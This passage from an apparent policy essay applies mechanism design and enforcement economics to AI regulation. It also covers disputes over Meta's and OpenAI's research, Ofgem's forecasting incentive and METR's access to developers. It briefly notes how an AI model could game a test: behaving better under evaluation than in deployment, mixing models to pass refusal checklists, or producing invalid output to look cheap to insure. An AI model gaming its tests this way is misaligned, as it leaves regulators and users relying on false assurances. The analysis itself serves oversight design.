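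Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped because the method was flawed. LegalReader quotes him as saying that the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that it failed. These effects are a real difficulty, because people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly, and researchers cannot give them a placebo. But a flawed pilot is also a reason to design a better study. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the filing's quotations, which Stone called cherry-picked, and the underlying documents were not public at the time.

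*Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg emailed his senior managers in September 2021 to ask whether Meta should stop studying mental health harms. The Wall Street Journal had just reported on the company's internal research about teenage girls. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reports that he also observed that Apple "doesn't seem to study" such problems. Meta's research had become public through a leak, without any disclosure law requiring it. A company that expects leaks and lawsuits may treat any bad finding as one it will eventually have to disclose, which gives it a reason not to look.

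But the fact that Meta considered stopping research does not mean it did. According to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*, managers discussed disbanding some teams but preferred to centralise control of sensitive studies. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

Meta has also given up some control over findings. It worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 US election and said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had no authority to restrict the results. Michael Wagner, who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said the project was not a model for future collaborations.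 A company can refuse permission for such research.

### OpenAI's economic research

The best-known dispute of this kind at an AI developer is about publishing findings rather than looking for them. In late 2025, four anonymous sources told the magazine WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects (beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the article). The sources said this had contributed to at least two employees leaving. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who reportedly wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm".

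OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the field's leading company, also had to take responsibility for outcomes. Staff could read this as a call to work on solutions or as a warning about bad news.

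OpenAI has since published research on AI's effects on jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) analyses 921 occupations, covering 148 million US jobs, to identify which face automation. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting. The company does study the subject, but these reports cannot show whether it held back earlier findings. Comparing a list of the projects its economists started with what they published would help, but it would still miss studies that researchers never proposed because they expected managers to object.

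### Why developers test anyway

Developers need to know what a model can do before they can sell it, and some tests of useful skills also reveal dangerous ones. For example, a model that is good at finding bugs in customers' software is probably also good at finding weaknesses to attack. A developer can more easily avoid learning whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, because few customers would pay for that skill.

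Developers can also use what they learn to manage risks. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share safety-critical information with one another as well as with governments, and argue that this would help developers make better decisions. A developer that skipped its own tests could still learn about a danger from a competitor's tests.

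Customers want to know about risks they can guard against. Polinsky and Shavell note that firms have more reason to investigate a risk when buyers can take precautions, and give the example of a drug that is safer with meals. A hospital that knows where a model makes mistakes can have a doctor check those answers, so it may prefer a developer that tests thoroughly. But customers have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could harm other people.

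Employees may also press for tests, and managers who refuse may lose those employees or face public criticism. Six current and former Meta researchers made sworn declarations about the company's practices. Cunningham now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*. A bad result is harder to hide when employees might speak out, but managers may also decide not to approve the study for that reason.

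Legal liability can cost a firm far more than a regulator's penalty. DuPont set aside $108 million for settlements over water pollution, and medical monitoring could have cost it up to $235 million (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*). In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Newsday, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

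Whether liability encourages testing depends on what makes a firm liable. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause harm of 500. A test that always finds the flaw costs 5, and fixing it costs 50. The developer's expected cost is:

| Liability rule | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | 50 | 10 |
| Pays only for harm it knew could happen | 0 | 10 |
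| Pays for all harm, but has only 50 to pay with | 5 | 10 |

The developer tests only if it must pay for all harm and can afford to. Polinsky and Shavell reached a similar conclusion about strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. Buyers then expect full compensation, so a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm does not pay, and the duty still discourages testing. Actual lawsuits often fall between these two rules, because plaintiffs can use a company's internal research to argue that its managers knew of the danger.

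## Payment schemes that make honest reports the cheaper choice

A firm that hides its costs or avoids a test usually does so because honesty would be expensive. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that people who know more than the rule-maker still act as the rule-maker wants. A scheme is incentive-compatible if a firm does best by reporting truthfully. Officials who use such a scheme depend less on inspections and fines.

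The earlier rule would prevent 60 of harm and cost a firm anything from zero to 100. The reviewer could offer the firm an exemption for a fee of 60 instead of asking for its cost. A firm with a cost of 40 would obey the rule, and one with a cost of 90 would pay the fee. A fully informed reviewer would want the same outcome, so the expected net benefit is again 18. The fee doesn't change the net benefit because it only moves money from the firm to the government.

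The government could instead pay the firm 60 to accept the rule. The firm would make the same choices, but it would gain 18 on average instead of losing 42. Under both schemes, officials need a correct figure for the harm the rule would prevent. If a developer convinces them that this figure is only 20, they will set the fee at 20, and the firm with a cost of 40 will pay that to avoid the rule. Most of the classic schemes have this limit, because they reveal a firm's costs but assume that officials already know the harm.

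### Kwerel's permits

In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel proposed a scheme for a regulator who can measure pollution but does not know what it costs firms to reduce it. It has four steps:

1. The regulator explains the rules and asks firms what it would cost to cut their emissions.
2. It finds the level of emissions, L, at which the reported cost of cutting one more ton equals the damage that ton would do.
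3. It issues L permits, each good for one ton, and promises to pay firms an amount e for every permit they hold but do not use. It sets e equal to the damage done by the last permitted ton.
4. Firms buy and trade the permits.

Suppose an unregulated industry emits 100 tons. When emissions are at L tons, one more ton does L dollars of damage, and cutting one more ton costs 100 − L dollars. If firms report their costs truthfully, the regulator sets L and e at 50. The permits sell for $50 each, or $2,500 in total. Cutting emissions from 100 tons to 50 costs another $1,250, so the industry pays $3,750 in all.

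| Cost that firms claim | Permits issued, and payment for each unused one | Tons emitted | Permit price | Permits, less payments received | Cutting emissions | Industry's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 − L | 40 | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $1,800 | $4,200 |
| 100 − L (true) | 50 | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| 120 − L | 60 | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $1,800 | $4,200 |

If firms exaggerate the cost and claim 120 − L, the regulator issues 60 permits and offers $60 for each unused one. At 60 tons, cutting another ton really costs $40, so firms keep cutting and handing in permits until emissions fall to 40 tons. Nobody will sell a permit for less than the $60 the regulator pays, so the permit price becomes $60. If firms understate the cost and claim 80 − L, the regulator issues only 40 permits. Cutting another ton then really costs $60, so firms bid the permit price up to $60.

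The permit price is always the larger of the real cost of cutting another ton and the payment for an unused permit. *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2006) shows that this price is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which happens when firms tell the truth. Firms have no reason to lie, since a higher price always raises their costs.

This works only if firms pay the full market price for their permits. If the regulator gave the permits away, honest firms would pay only the $1,250 cost of cutting emissions. Firms that claimed 120 − L would spend $1,800 on cutting emissions but receive $1,200 for 20 unused permits, for a net cost of $600. If they claimed 200 − L, they would get 100 free permits and an offer of $100 for each. They could then spend $5,000 to stop polluting altogether and sell the permits for $10,000, for a net gain of $5,000.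 Montero proved that with free permits, firms exaggerate as much as they can.

Auctioning the permits does not solve the problem if a few large firms can hold the price down, or if firms agree to bid low. Firms that expect to buy permits for almost nothing have the same reason to exaggerate as firms that get them free. Montero adds that even an auction with many bidders can end with a price far below the competitive one.

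Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, point out two other limits. The scheme becomes unwieldy if one firm's pollution does more damage per ton than another's, because each firm would need its own permit price. Honesty is also a firm's best choice only if it expects the other firms to be honest. If the others exaggerate, a firm can lower the permit price by understating its own costs.

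Dasgupta and colleagues proposed taxing each firm on the damage from all pollution plus the other firms' costs of cutting theirs. The tax and the firm's own costs of cutting pollution add up to the total cost to society, so the firm wants that total to be as low as possible. It therefore does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the other firms report.

Montero's version is simpler. The regulator auctions the permits without offering to buy any back, then refunds part of the money. The share it refunds is:

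refund share = 1 − total damage / (permits × damage from the last ton)

In the example, total damage is L²/2 and the last ton does L of damage, so the share is one half. The table shows the total cost to a single firm that buys all the permits.

| Cost that the firm claims | Free permits | Full price | Half refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 − L | $1,800 | $3,400 | $2,600 |
| 100 − L (true) | $1,250 | $3,750 | $2,500 |
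| 120 − L | $800 | $4,400 | $2,600 |

The firm exaggerates its costs if permits are free and understates them if it has to pay full price. With the refund, it pays exactly for the damage it does, so reporting honestly costs it the least.

In *Tell the Truth or Not?* (2019), Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues tested all three versions on 623 students at a Malaysian university. Each student played a firm that had to report how much it would pollute without regulation, a figure only that student knew. Students played 20 paid rounds and had a calculator that showed what each report would earn them. They exaggerated when permits were free, understated when they paid full price, and almost always told the truth when they got a refund.

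When permits were free, the most profitable report was two to four times the true figure, and most groups ended up reporting close to that. The students seem to have looked for the most profitable report, and they reported honestly when that was most profitable. In industries of two or three firms, charging full price worked nearly as well as the refund, because each firm had less influence on the price. But the regulator in the experiment knew exactly how much damage pollution caused, and no AI regulator knows the harm from AI that precisely.

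### Menus of contracts

A regulator can also offer a firm several contracts and learn about its costs from the one it picks. David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the theory for a monopoly in 1982 and found that the regulator has to leave low-cost firms some profit to get truthful reports.

Suppose a government wants to pay a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities. Ten tests would be worth $100 million to the public, and five would be worth $60 million. Each test costs the developer either $4 million or $7 million, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which.

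| What the government offers | Public's net benefit if a test costs $4m | Public's net benefit if a test costs $7m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests for $70m | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| Ten tests for $40m | $60m | 0 (developer refuses) | $30m |
| Ten tests for $55m, or five for $35m | $45m | $25m | $35m |
| Ten tests at cost, if the government knew it | $60m | $30m | $45m |

The menu in the third row works best when the government doesn't know a developer's costs. A high-cost developer chooses the five-test option and breaks even, since it would lose $15 million on the ten-test option. A low-cost developer could make $15 million by posing as high-cost and running five tests, so the government has to let it make at least that much on the ten-test option. Economists call this profit an information rent.

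Under this menu, the government also buys too few tests from high-cost developers, to avoid overpaying low-cost ones. Ten tests would be worth more than five even at the high cost, but the government would have to pay $70 million for them, and a low-cost developer could then make $30 million by pretending to have high costs.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the theory in 1986 to a regulator who can see what a firm spent but not how hard it tried to save money. The regulator can offer the firm a choice between a fixed price and a contract that reimburses part of its spending. A firm that expects low costs picks the fixed price because it keeps whatever it saves, while a firm that expects high costs prefers the reimbursement.

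Paying enough to make every developer report honestly may not be worthwhile. *Little Green Lies* (Munro 2016) found that schemes that tolerate some lying can do better when firms can fake some claims but not others, particularly when honest firms would otherwise keep large profits. Suppose half of low-cost developers have accounts that would expose a false claim of high costs. The government could buy ten tests from everyone, paying $40 million to developers that report low costs and $70 million to those that report high costs. A quarter of all developers would lie undetected, but the public's average net benefit would be $37.5 million, compared with $35 million from the honest menu.

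### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

The British energy regulator Ofgem used a menu of this kind for years. Electricity and gas networks are monopolies, so Ofgem decides how much each company may collect from its customers over several years, relying partly on the company's own spending forecast. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it has a reason to overstate its forecast.

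Ofgem introduced the Information Quality Incentive in 2004 to counter this. The company's forecast determined its allowance, its share of any saving or overspend, and an upfront reward or penalty.

company's gain = upfront reward + share × (allowance − actual spending)

Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the full matrix for the transmission networks, which carry energy over long distances. The table reproduces part of it, for a company whose spending Ofgem itself estimated at £100 million. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

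| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 | Forecast 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 | 110 |
| Company's share | 50% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Upfront reward | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 | −1.81 | −3.50 |
| Gain if it spends 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| Gain if it spends 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 | −3.50 |
| Gain if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 | −7.50 |
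| Gain if it spends 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | **−11.38** | −11.50 |
| Gain if it spends 140 | −17.50 | −16.63 | −16.00 | −15.63 | **−15.50** |

In each row, the company does best when its forecast matches what it spends. For example, a company that forecasts £120 million and spends £120 million bears 45% of a £15 million overspend and pays £0.25 million upfront, for a total loss of £7 million. If it had forecast £140 million, its allowance would have been £5 million higher, but the larger upfront penalty would have left it £0.5 million worse off.

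The scheme's weakness is that it rewarded honesty so little. A company that spent £100 million lost only £0.12 million if it had forecast £110 million instead of the accurate figure. The matrix for local gas networks penalised inflated forecasts even less. In Ofgem's example, a company that spent £85 million after forecasting £105 million earned just £0.3 million less than it would have with an accurate forecast.

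Companies could easily recover these losses if their forecasts influenced Ofgem's own estimate. If a forecast of £110 million led Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to £102 million, a company that spent £100 million would end up about £0.9 million better off than with an honest forecast. This could have happened with the local electricity networks, because Ofgem based its estimates for them partly on comparisons of the companies' submissions. Ofgem also worried that companies would hold back ambitious forecasts for fear that it would use them to set lower allowances.

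More than halfway through the price controls that began in 2013, Ofgem found that companies' forecasts were systematically higher than what they now expected to spend. The gap was as large as 23% for some groups of companies. Some of it may have come from genuine savings, which the scheme was meant to encourage, and some from forecasts that were too high from the start. Ofgem could not separate the two, and researchers had the same problem with pollution rules.

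The companies also argued over the scheme's design. NERA's *Review of Frontier on IQI* (2008) records that consultants for the network owner CE Electric suggested a stronger reward for low forecasts, and that EDF Energy then hired NERA to review the idea. Such a change could make it more profitable to forecast too low than to forecast honestly. If Ofgem had added £0.1 million for every £1 million cut from the forecast, a company that expected to spend £120 million would have gained about £0.9 million by forecasting £110 million.

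In the price control for local electricity networks, Ofgem also moved the break-even point after companies had submitted their plans, so that some would still earn a reward. It argued that companies would stop making good forecasts if it removed the rewards they expected. British Gas, which pays the networks to carry its energy, replied that rewarding poor forecasts would weaken the incentive, and it appealed. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that the competition authority partly agreed and cut the networks' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4%. A company deciding whether to report honestly therefore had to guess which rules would apply later.

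Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to drop the scheme for the next round of price controls. In 2018 Ofgem had considered keeping it with stronger rewards, which would have raised the cost of the £20 million exaggeration in the gas example from £0.3 million to £2 million. Another option was to let companies keep a larger share of savings only where Ofgem could estimate costs without their help. For example, if Ofgem could do this for 60% of a company's spending, it could let the company keep 50% of the savings on that part and none on the rest, which is 30% overall.

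After more than a decade of trying to get honest forecasts through a menu, Ofgem chose something close to this second option, putting more weight on what it could check for itself. Oxera (2020) describes Ofgem's proposal for the local electricity networks, which tied each company's share to Ofgem's confidence in the costs and added a Business Plan Incentive to reward good plans. Oxera (2025) reports that the incentive was still part of Ofgem's decisions in December 2025.

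### Limited release before full release

Economists have also begun to design schemes for AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers and the regulator may honestly disagree about risk, and that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator. The regulator does not know how optimistic each developer is.

Suppose a model would bring benefits of 60 a year. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that it would also do harm of 300 a year, while the developer puts the chance at 5%. After a year, everyone will know whether the model is harmful, and it can be withdrawn if it is. The table shows what each expects over two years. The developer's column assumes that the developer earns all the benefits and pays for all the harm.

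| Plan | Regulator's estimate | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 12 | 102 |
| Trial with 5% of users, then decide | 40.5 | 59.25 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The developer would choose full release even though it would have to pay for any damage, because it does not expect to do any. It would work better to charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. But developers would still choose trials of different sizes depending on how optimistic they privately were, and a single tax rate cannot correct for all of them. The ideal tax would be higher for more optimistic developers, but if the regulator asked them what they believed, they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

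Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a rule in two stages. If the regulator is confident enough that an AI model is safe, it allows full release. Otherwise it limits the number of users at first, then approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model, depending on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it sets the limits using its own estimates and the trial's results. In their theoretical model, this rule produces the best possible outcome by the regulator's own judgment. But a regulator that was too pessimistic would still block useful products.

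The scheme still depends on honest data. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the results of the trial, but in practice the developer would probably collect them and could leave out the worst incidents. They also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, which is reasonable for misinformation but less so for help with a biological weapon, where one user in a small trial could cause severe harm. If a release cannot be reversed, for example because anyone can download and keep the model, their rule reduces to allowing or forbidding the release from the start.

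They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited first stage. Anthropic ran this trial voluntarily, whereas a regulator could require one under their rule.

### A bet that only compliant models expect to win

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) proposes that developers pay a fee to enter the market and then choose a licence from a menu. Each licence ties what a developer can earn to how its model performs on the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer with a non-compliant model cannot expect to recover the fee, while one with a compliant model can expect a profit.

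In one experiment, the fee was 15 and the most a developer could earn was 250. The simplest licence with these numbers would let a developer earn 250 if its model passed a test and nothing if it failed. If a non-compliant model has at most a 6% chance of passing, its developer expects to earn no more than the fee (0.06 × 250 = 15). A developer whose model has a 75% chance of passing expects to earn 187.5. The regulator does not have to know which models comply, because developers with non-compliant models should choose not to pay the fee.

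Singh and colleagues proved that such a menu exists only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Formally, the probability distributions of non-compliant models' test results must form a "credal set", which is a closed and convex set. Checklists usually don't meet this condition.

Suppose a model must refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests about biology and the same share of those about hacking. Model A refuses all the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that sends each request to A or B at random will refuse 80% of each kind and pass. A user who wanted help with hacking could repeat the request until it reached model A.

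The regulator cannot design a menu that keeps out A and B but admits an honest model that refuses 80% of each kind, because the honest model's results look the same as the mixture's. If the regulator tightens the rule until the mixture fails, the honest model fails too. If it replaces the checklist with a single average score, a pass mark of 75% would admit model A, which averages 80% despite its poor record on hacking.

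The experiments were small. In one, Singh and colleagues compared two systems for telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The non-compliant system tended to judge by the background, because almost all the waterbirds in its training data were shown against water. Its licence never recovered the fee, while the compliant system's licence reached the maximum of 250. The result shows the method can work on a simple, well-defined fault, but nobody has tried it on a frontier model or with a real company's money at stake.

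The bet also relies on developers acting rationally and on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does with customers. If a model behaves better during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, its developer would win a bet that it otherwise would have lost.

### Using these schemes for AI

Kwerel's permits need enough buyers that none can control the price, which rules them out for the most advanced models, because only a few companies build those. The other schemes can work with a single firm. Ofgem could compare costs across many network companies doing similar work. AI developers are fewer and differ more in what they build, so an AI regulator would find it harder to produce an independent estimate.

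A more basic problem is that AI harm has no agreed unit. A regulator can issue permits for sulphur dioxide by the ton, but training compute is a poor measure of AI risk. The regulator would also need to put a money value on the harm before it could set an exemption fee, a refund or a price for safety tests. Singh and colleagues' licences avoid this step, but the regulator still has to choose a test and a pass mark. Under the two-stage rule, it has to judge whether the benefits of wider release exceed the harm.

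Ofgem's scheme seems the best fit for compliance costs because it compares only forecast and actual spending, so it needs no measure of harm. It would be more useful once a government had committed itself to a rule and was deciding details, such as how much to help smaller companies with the cost. Before then, a developer might stop the rule altogether by exaggerating its cost, whereas the network companies could not avoid their work that way. In Ofgem's matrix, a company that spent £100 million lost £0.5 million by forecasting £120 million. If the same exaggeration had even a 1% chance of preventing a rule that would cost a developer £100 million, it would be worth £1 million on average. If it succeeded, there would be no actual spending to compare with the forecast.

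Catastrophic losses could exceed everything a developer owns, which favours schemes that charge or restrict the developer in advance. A 0.1% yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, which a large developer might be able to pay, though it could never pay the full $1 trillion. But much of the evidence for the 0.1% estimate would come from the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues found that if a developer cannot pay more than its sales revenue, charging it after the harm fails even when everyone agrees on the risk. Their two-stage rule still works under that limit.

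The licence bet avoids the problem in another way, since the developer can lose only its fee and the tests settle the bet before any disaster. But detecting rare failures takes many tests. Suppose a model is non-compliant if it fails at least one request in 10,000. The regulator would need about 28,000 tests to limit such a model's chance of passing without a failure to 6%. A model that failed only one request in 100,000 would still have about a 75% chance of passing. Running 28,000 tests is feasible for automated tests of simple refusals, but not for tests that each take an expert several days.

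All these schemes also need powers that AI regulators mostly lack. The laws in California and New York rely on disclosure duties and penalties, not payments that vary with a developer's forecasts. To run the licence bet, a regulator would have to control what a developer can earn. If a company valued market entry at 1,000 rather than 250, a 6% chance of passing would be worth 60, four times the fee, so it would take the bet even with a bad model. The two-stage rule requires the power to stop a release, but US government testers currently see models early only if the developer agrees.

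A regulator that cannot pay or charge developers could offer them a trade between other things they care about, such as more time in exchange for more scrutiny. For instance, it could set a standard deadline of 30 weeks but allow 60 weeks for any developer that opens its accounts and work plans to an outside auditor. Suppose the audit costs a developer the equivalent of $3 million. A developer that needs 60 weeks might lose $20 million by rushing, so it would accept the audit. If a developer could be ready in 25 weeks, the extra time might be worth only $2 million to it, so it would take the standard deadline. Officials would learn which developers needed longer without paying anyone, but they would need good estimates of how much developers value the extra time and how much they mind the audit.

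## Audits, penalties and protection for insiders

A regulator that cannot pay developers for honest reports can still punish false ones. Punishment deters a false report only if, on average, it costs the developer more than the report is worth:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

Suppose a developer earns an extra $500 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing a model several months early. If officials have a 20% chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion to make hiding the result unprofitable on average. If audits or tips from employees raised the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough.

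### How large the penalties are

California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty on a large developer at $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Offences include giving the Commission misleading information in reply to a formal request. The table applies these limits to a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

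| Penalty | Amount | Largest gain it outweighs at a 20% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter a lie worth $500m |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | $200,000 | Cannot deter it |
| SB 53, 50 violations | $50m | $10m | Cannot deter it |
| EU AI Act, maximum | $600m | $120m | 83% |
| Penalty in the example | $2.5bn | $500m | 20% |

A developer caught lying may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw a model, as well as pay a fine, so SB 53 can still deter some lies. But the fine alone would not stop a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

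Nobody knows the real chance of catching a false AI risk report, but economists have estimated the chance for corporate fraud. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. Those companies came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. The paper concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. At that rate, the penalty in the example would have to be $1.5 billion.

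Very large penalties also frighten honest developers, because courts make mistakes. Suppose an honest developer still has a 2% chance of a penalty. Lying then adds only 18 percentage points to its risk, so the penalty has to rise to about $2.8 billion to deter it. Honest developers would lose an average of $56 million per report, and might respond by publishing as little as the law allows. Better detection deters lying without this side effect if it does not also produce more false accusations.

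No finite penalty deters a lie that cannot be detected, because the expected penalty is zero. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers a company that insures an AI agent under the name of a reliable model and then runs a less reliable one. Chen designs a menu of penalties that makes an honest report at least as profitable as a false one, but such a menu can work only if the insurer has some way to find out which model the company is running.

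Chen also shows how a contract can reward missing evidence. The insurer charges for each risky action an agent takes. If the agent's output is too badly formatted for the software to read, no action takes place and the insurer charges nothing. One model in Chen's data, Kimi-K2.5, produced invalid output about 36% of the time, and it would have looked cheap to insure under a contract that treated these failures as safe behaviour.

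Suppose the charge is $30 per completed action, a completed action is worth $20 to the company, and a failed one costs it $5. The company loses $10 when the agent succeeds and only $5 when it fails, so it prefers failure. A $5 fee for each failure would remove that advantage. A $30 fee would also remove it, and the insurer could set that fee without knowing what success and failure were worth to the company. AI regulators could similarly penalise a developer at least as much for a missing test log as for the worst result the log could have contained. Otherwise a developer could lower its chance of detection by deleting records.

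### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator can offer lower penalties to offenders who confess without weakening deterrence. The reduced penalty should be just below what an offender would expect to pay by staying silent.

In the example, a developer that has filed a false report faces a 20% chance of a $2.5 billion penalty, or $500 million on average. If it can confess and settle for $499 million, it will. The offer leaves the amount a developer expects to pay for lying almost unchanged, so it hardly affects the decision to lie. But the regulator gets a corrected record and no longer has to investigate the developers that confess, and those developers avoid the risk of a ruinous fine.

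A bigger discount would encourage lying. If confessing cost only $100 million, the developer could file the false report, earn $500 million, confess and keep $400 million. The discount should also shrink once an investigation begins. If the chance of detection has risen to 60%, the developer expects to lose $1.5 billion by staying silent, so the regulator can fine a developer that confesses nearly that much.

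Honest errors need different treatment. A developer that finds an old bug in its test software has done nothing that needs deterring, and a $499 million penalty would discourage it from looking for other bugs. Regulators often cannot tell an honest error from a lie, but they could require any developer that corrects a report to give up only what it gained from the error. An honest developer would then be about as well off as if it had reported correctly from the start, and a dishonest one would make no profit. The gain may be hard to measure, especially if it came from a rule that officials decided not to adopt.

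### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure the factories' emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

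- The experimenters assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some factories and repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At the other factories, which kept the old system, auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly.

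Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more accurately under the new rules, when their income did not depend on the factory, so incompetence does not explain the false readings.

The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly 28%. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most punishment once the regulator knew their true emissions. Honest audits probably would not have reduced pollution if the regulator had no power to punish.

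The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. The fixed fee was also higher than many factories had been paying, so some auditors may have reported more accurately partly because they could afford proper measurements. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a smaller effect.

The old audits would have misled a cost-benefit review. A reviewer who trusted them would have concluded that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, when only 41% did. The reviewer would have overestimated what the existing rule had achieved and seen little reason to enforce it better.

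### What AI evaluators see and who can overrule them

AI developers generally choose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. But the evaluator METR, which has found weaknesses in several of Anthropic's risk claims, has worked under terms that vary greatly between projects.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the developer could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model, some of its reasoning and answers to a safety checklist | Review and approve the text |
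| Pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, but not stop METR from disclosing that it had |

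The weaker terms did not always affect the findings. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote that METR removed some details of the checklist and some longer extracts of GPT-5's reasoning, but that these cuts did not affect the conclusions. He thought the company's review was reasonable for a publication that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A government that wanted to rely on such an evaluation would therefore need stricter terms.

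In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all their conclusions. A company's veto can still affect a review without being used, because an evaluator may soften a criticism to avoid a veto. Readers cannot tell whether this has happened, and they never learn that a vetoed review existed unless the evaluator is free to reveal it.

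Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by reading the redacted text. In a 2025 pilot, METR read Anthropic's draft risk report with and without redactions and asked for further evidence. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the full text and judged the redactions against four criteria. For the pilot with four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company, then asked which non-public evidence it could publish. The companies could keep a fact from being published, but they had no editorial control and could not change METR's opinion of it.

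In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that METR will publish its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members got company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The article's headline adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

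Wider access is an improvement, but it also gives a developer more to redact. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, for which METR had read only a risk report. METR saw far more for the November assessment, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it. Even so, METR was probably better informed in November.

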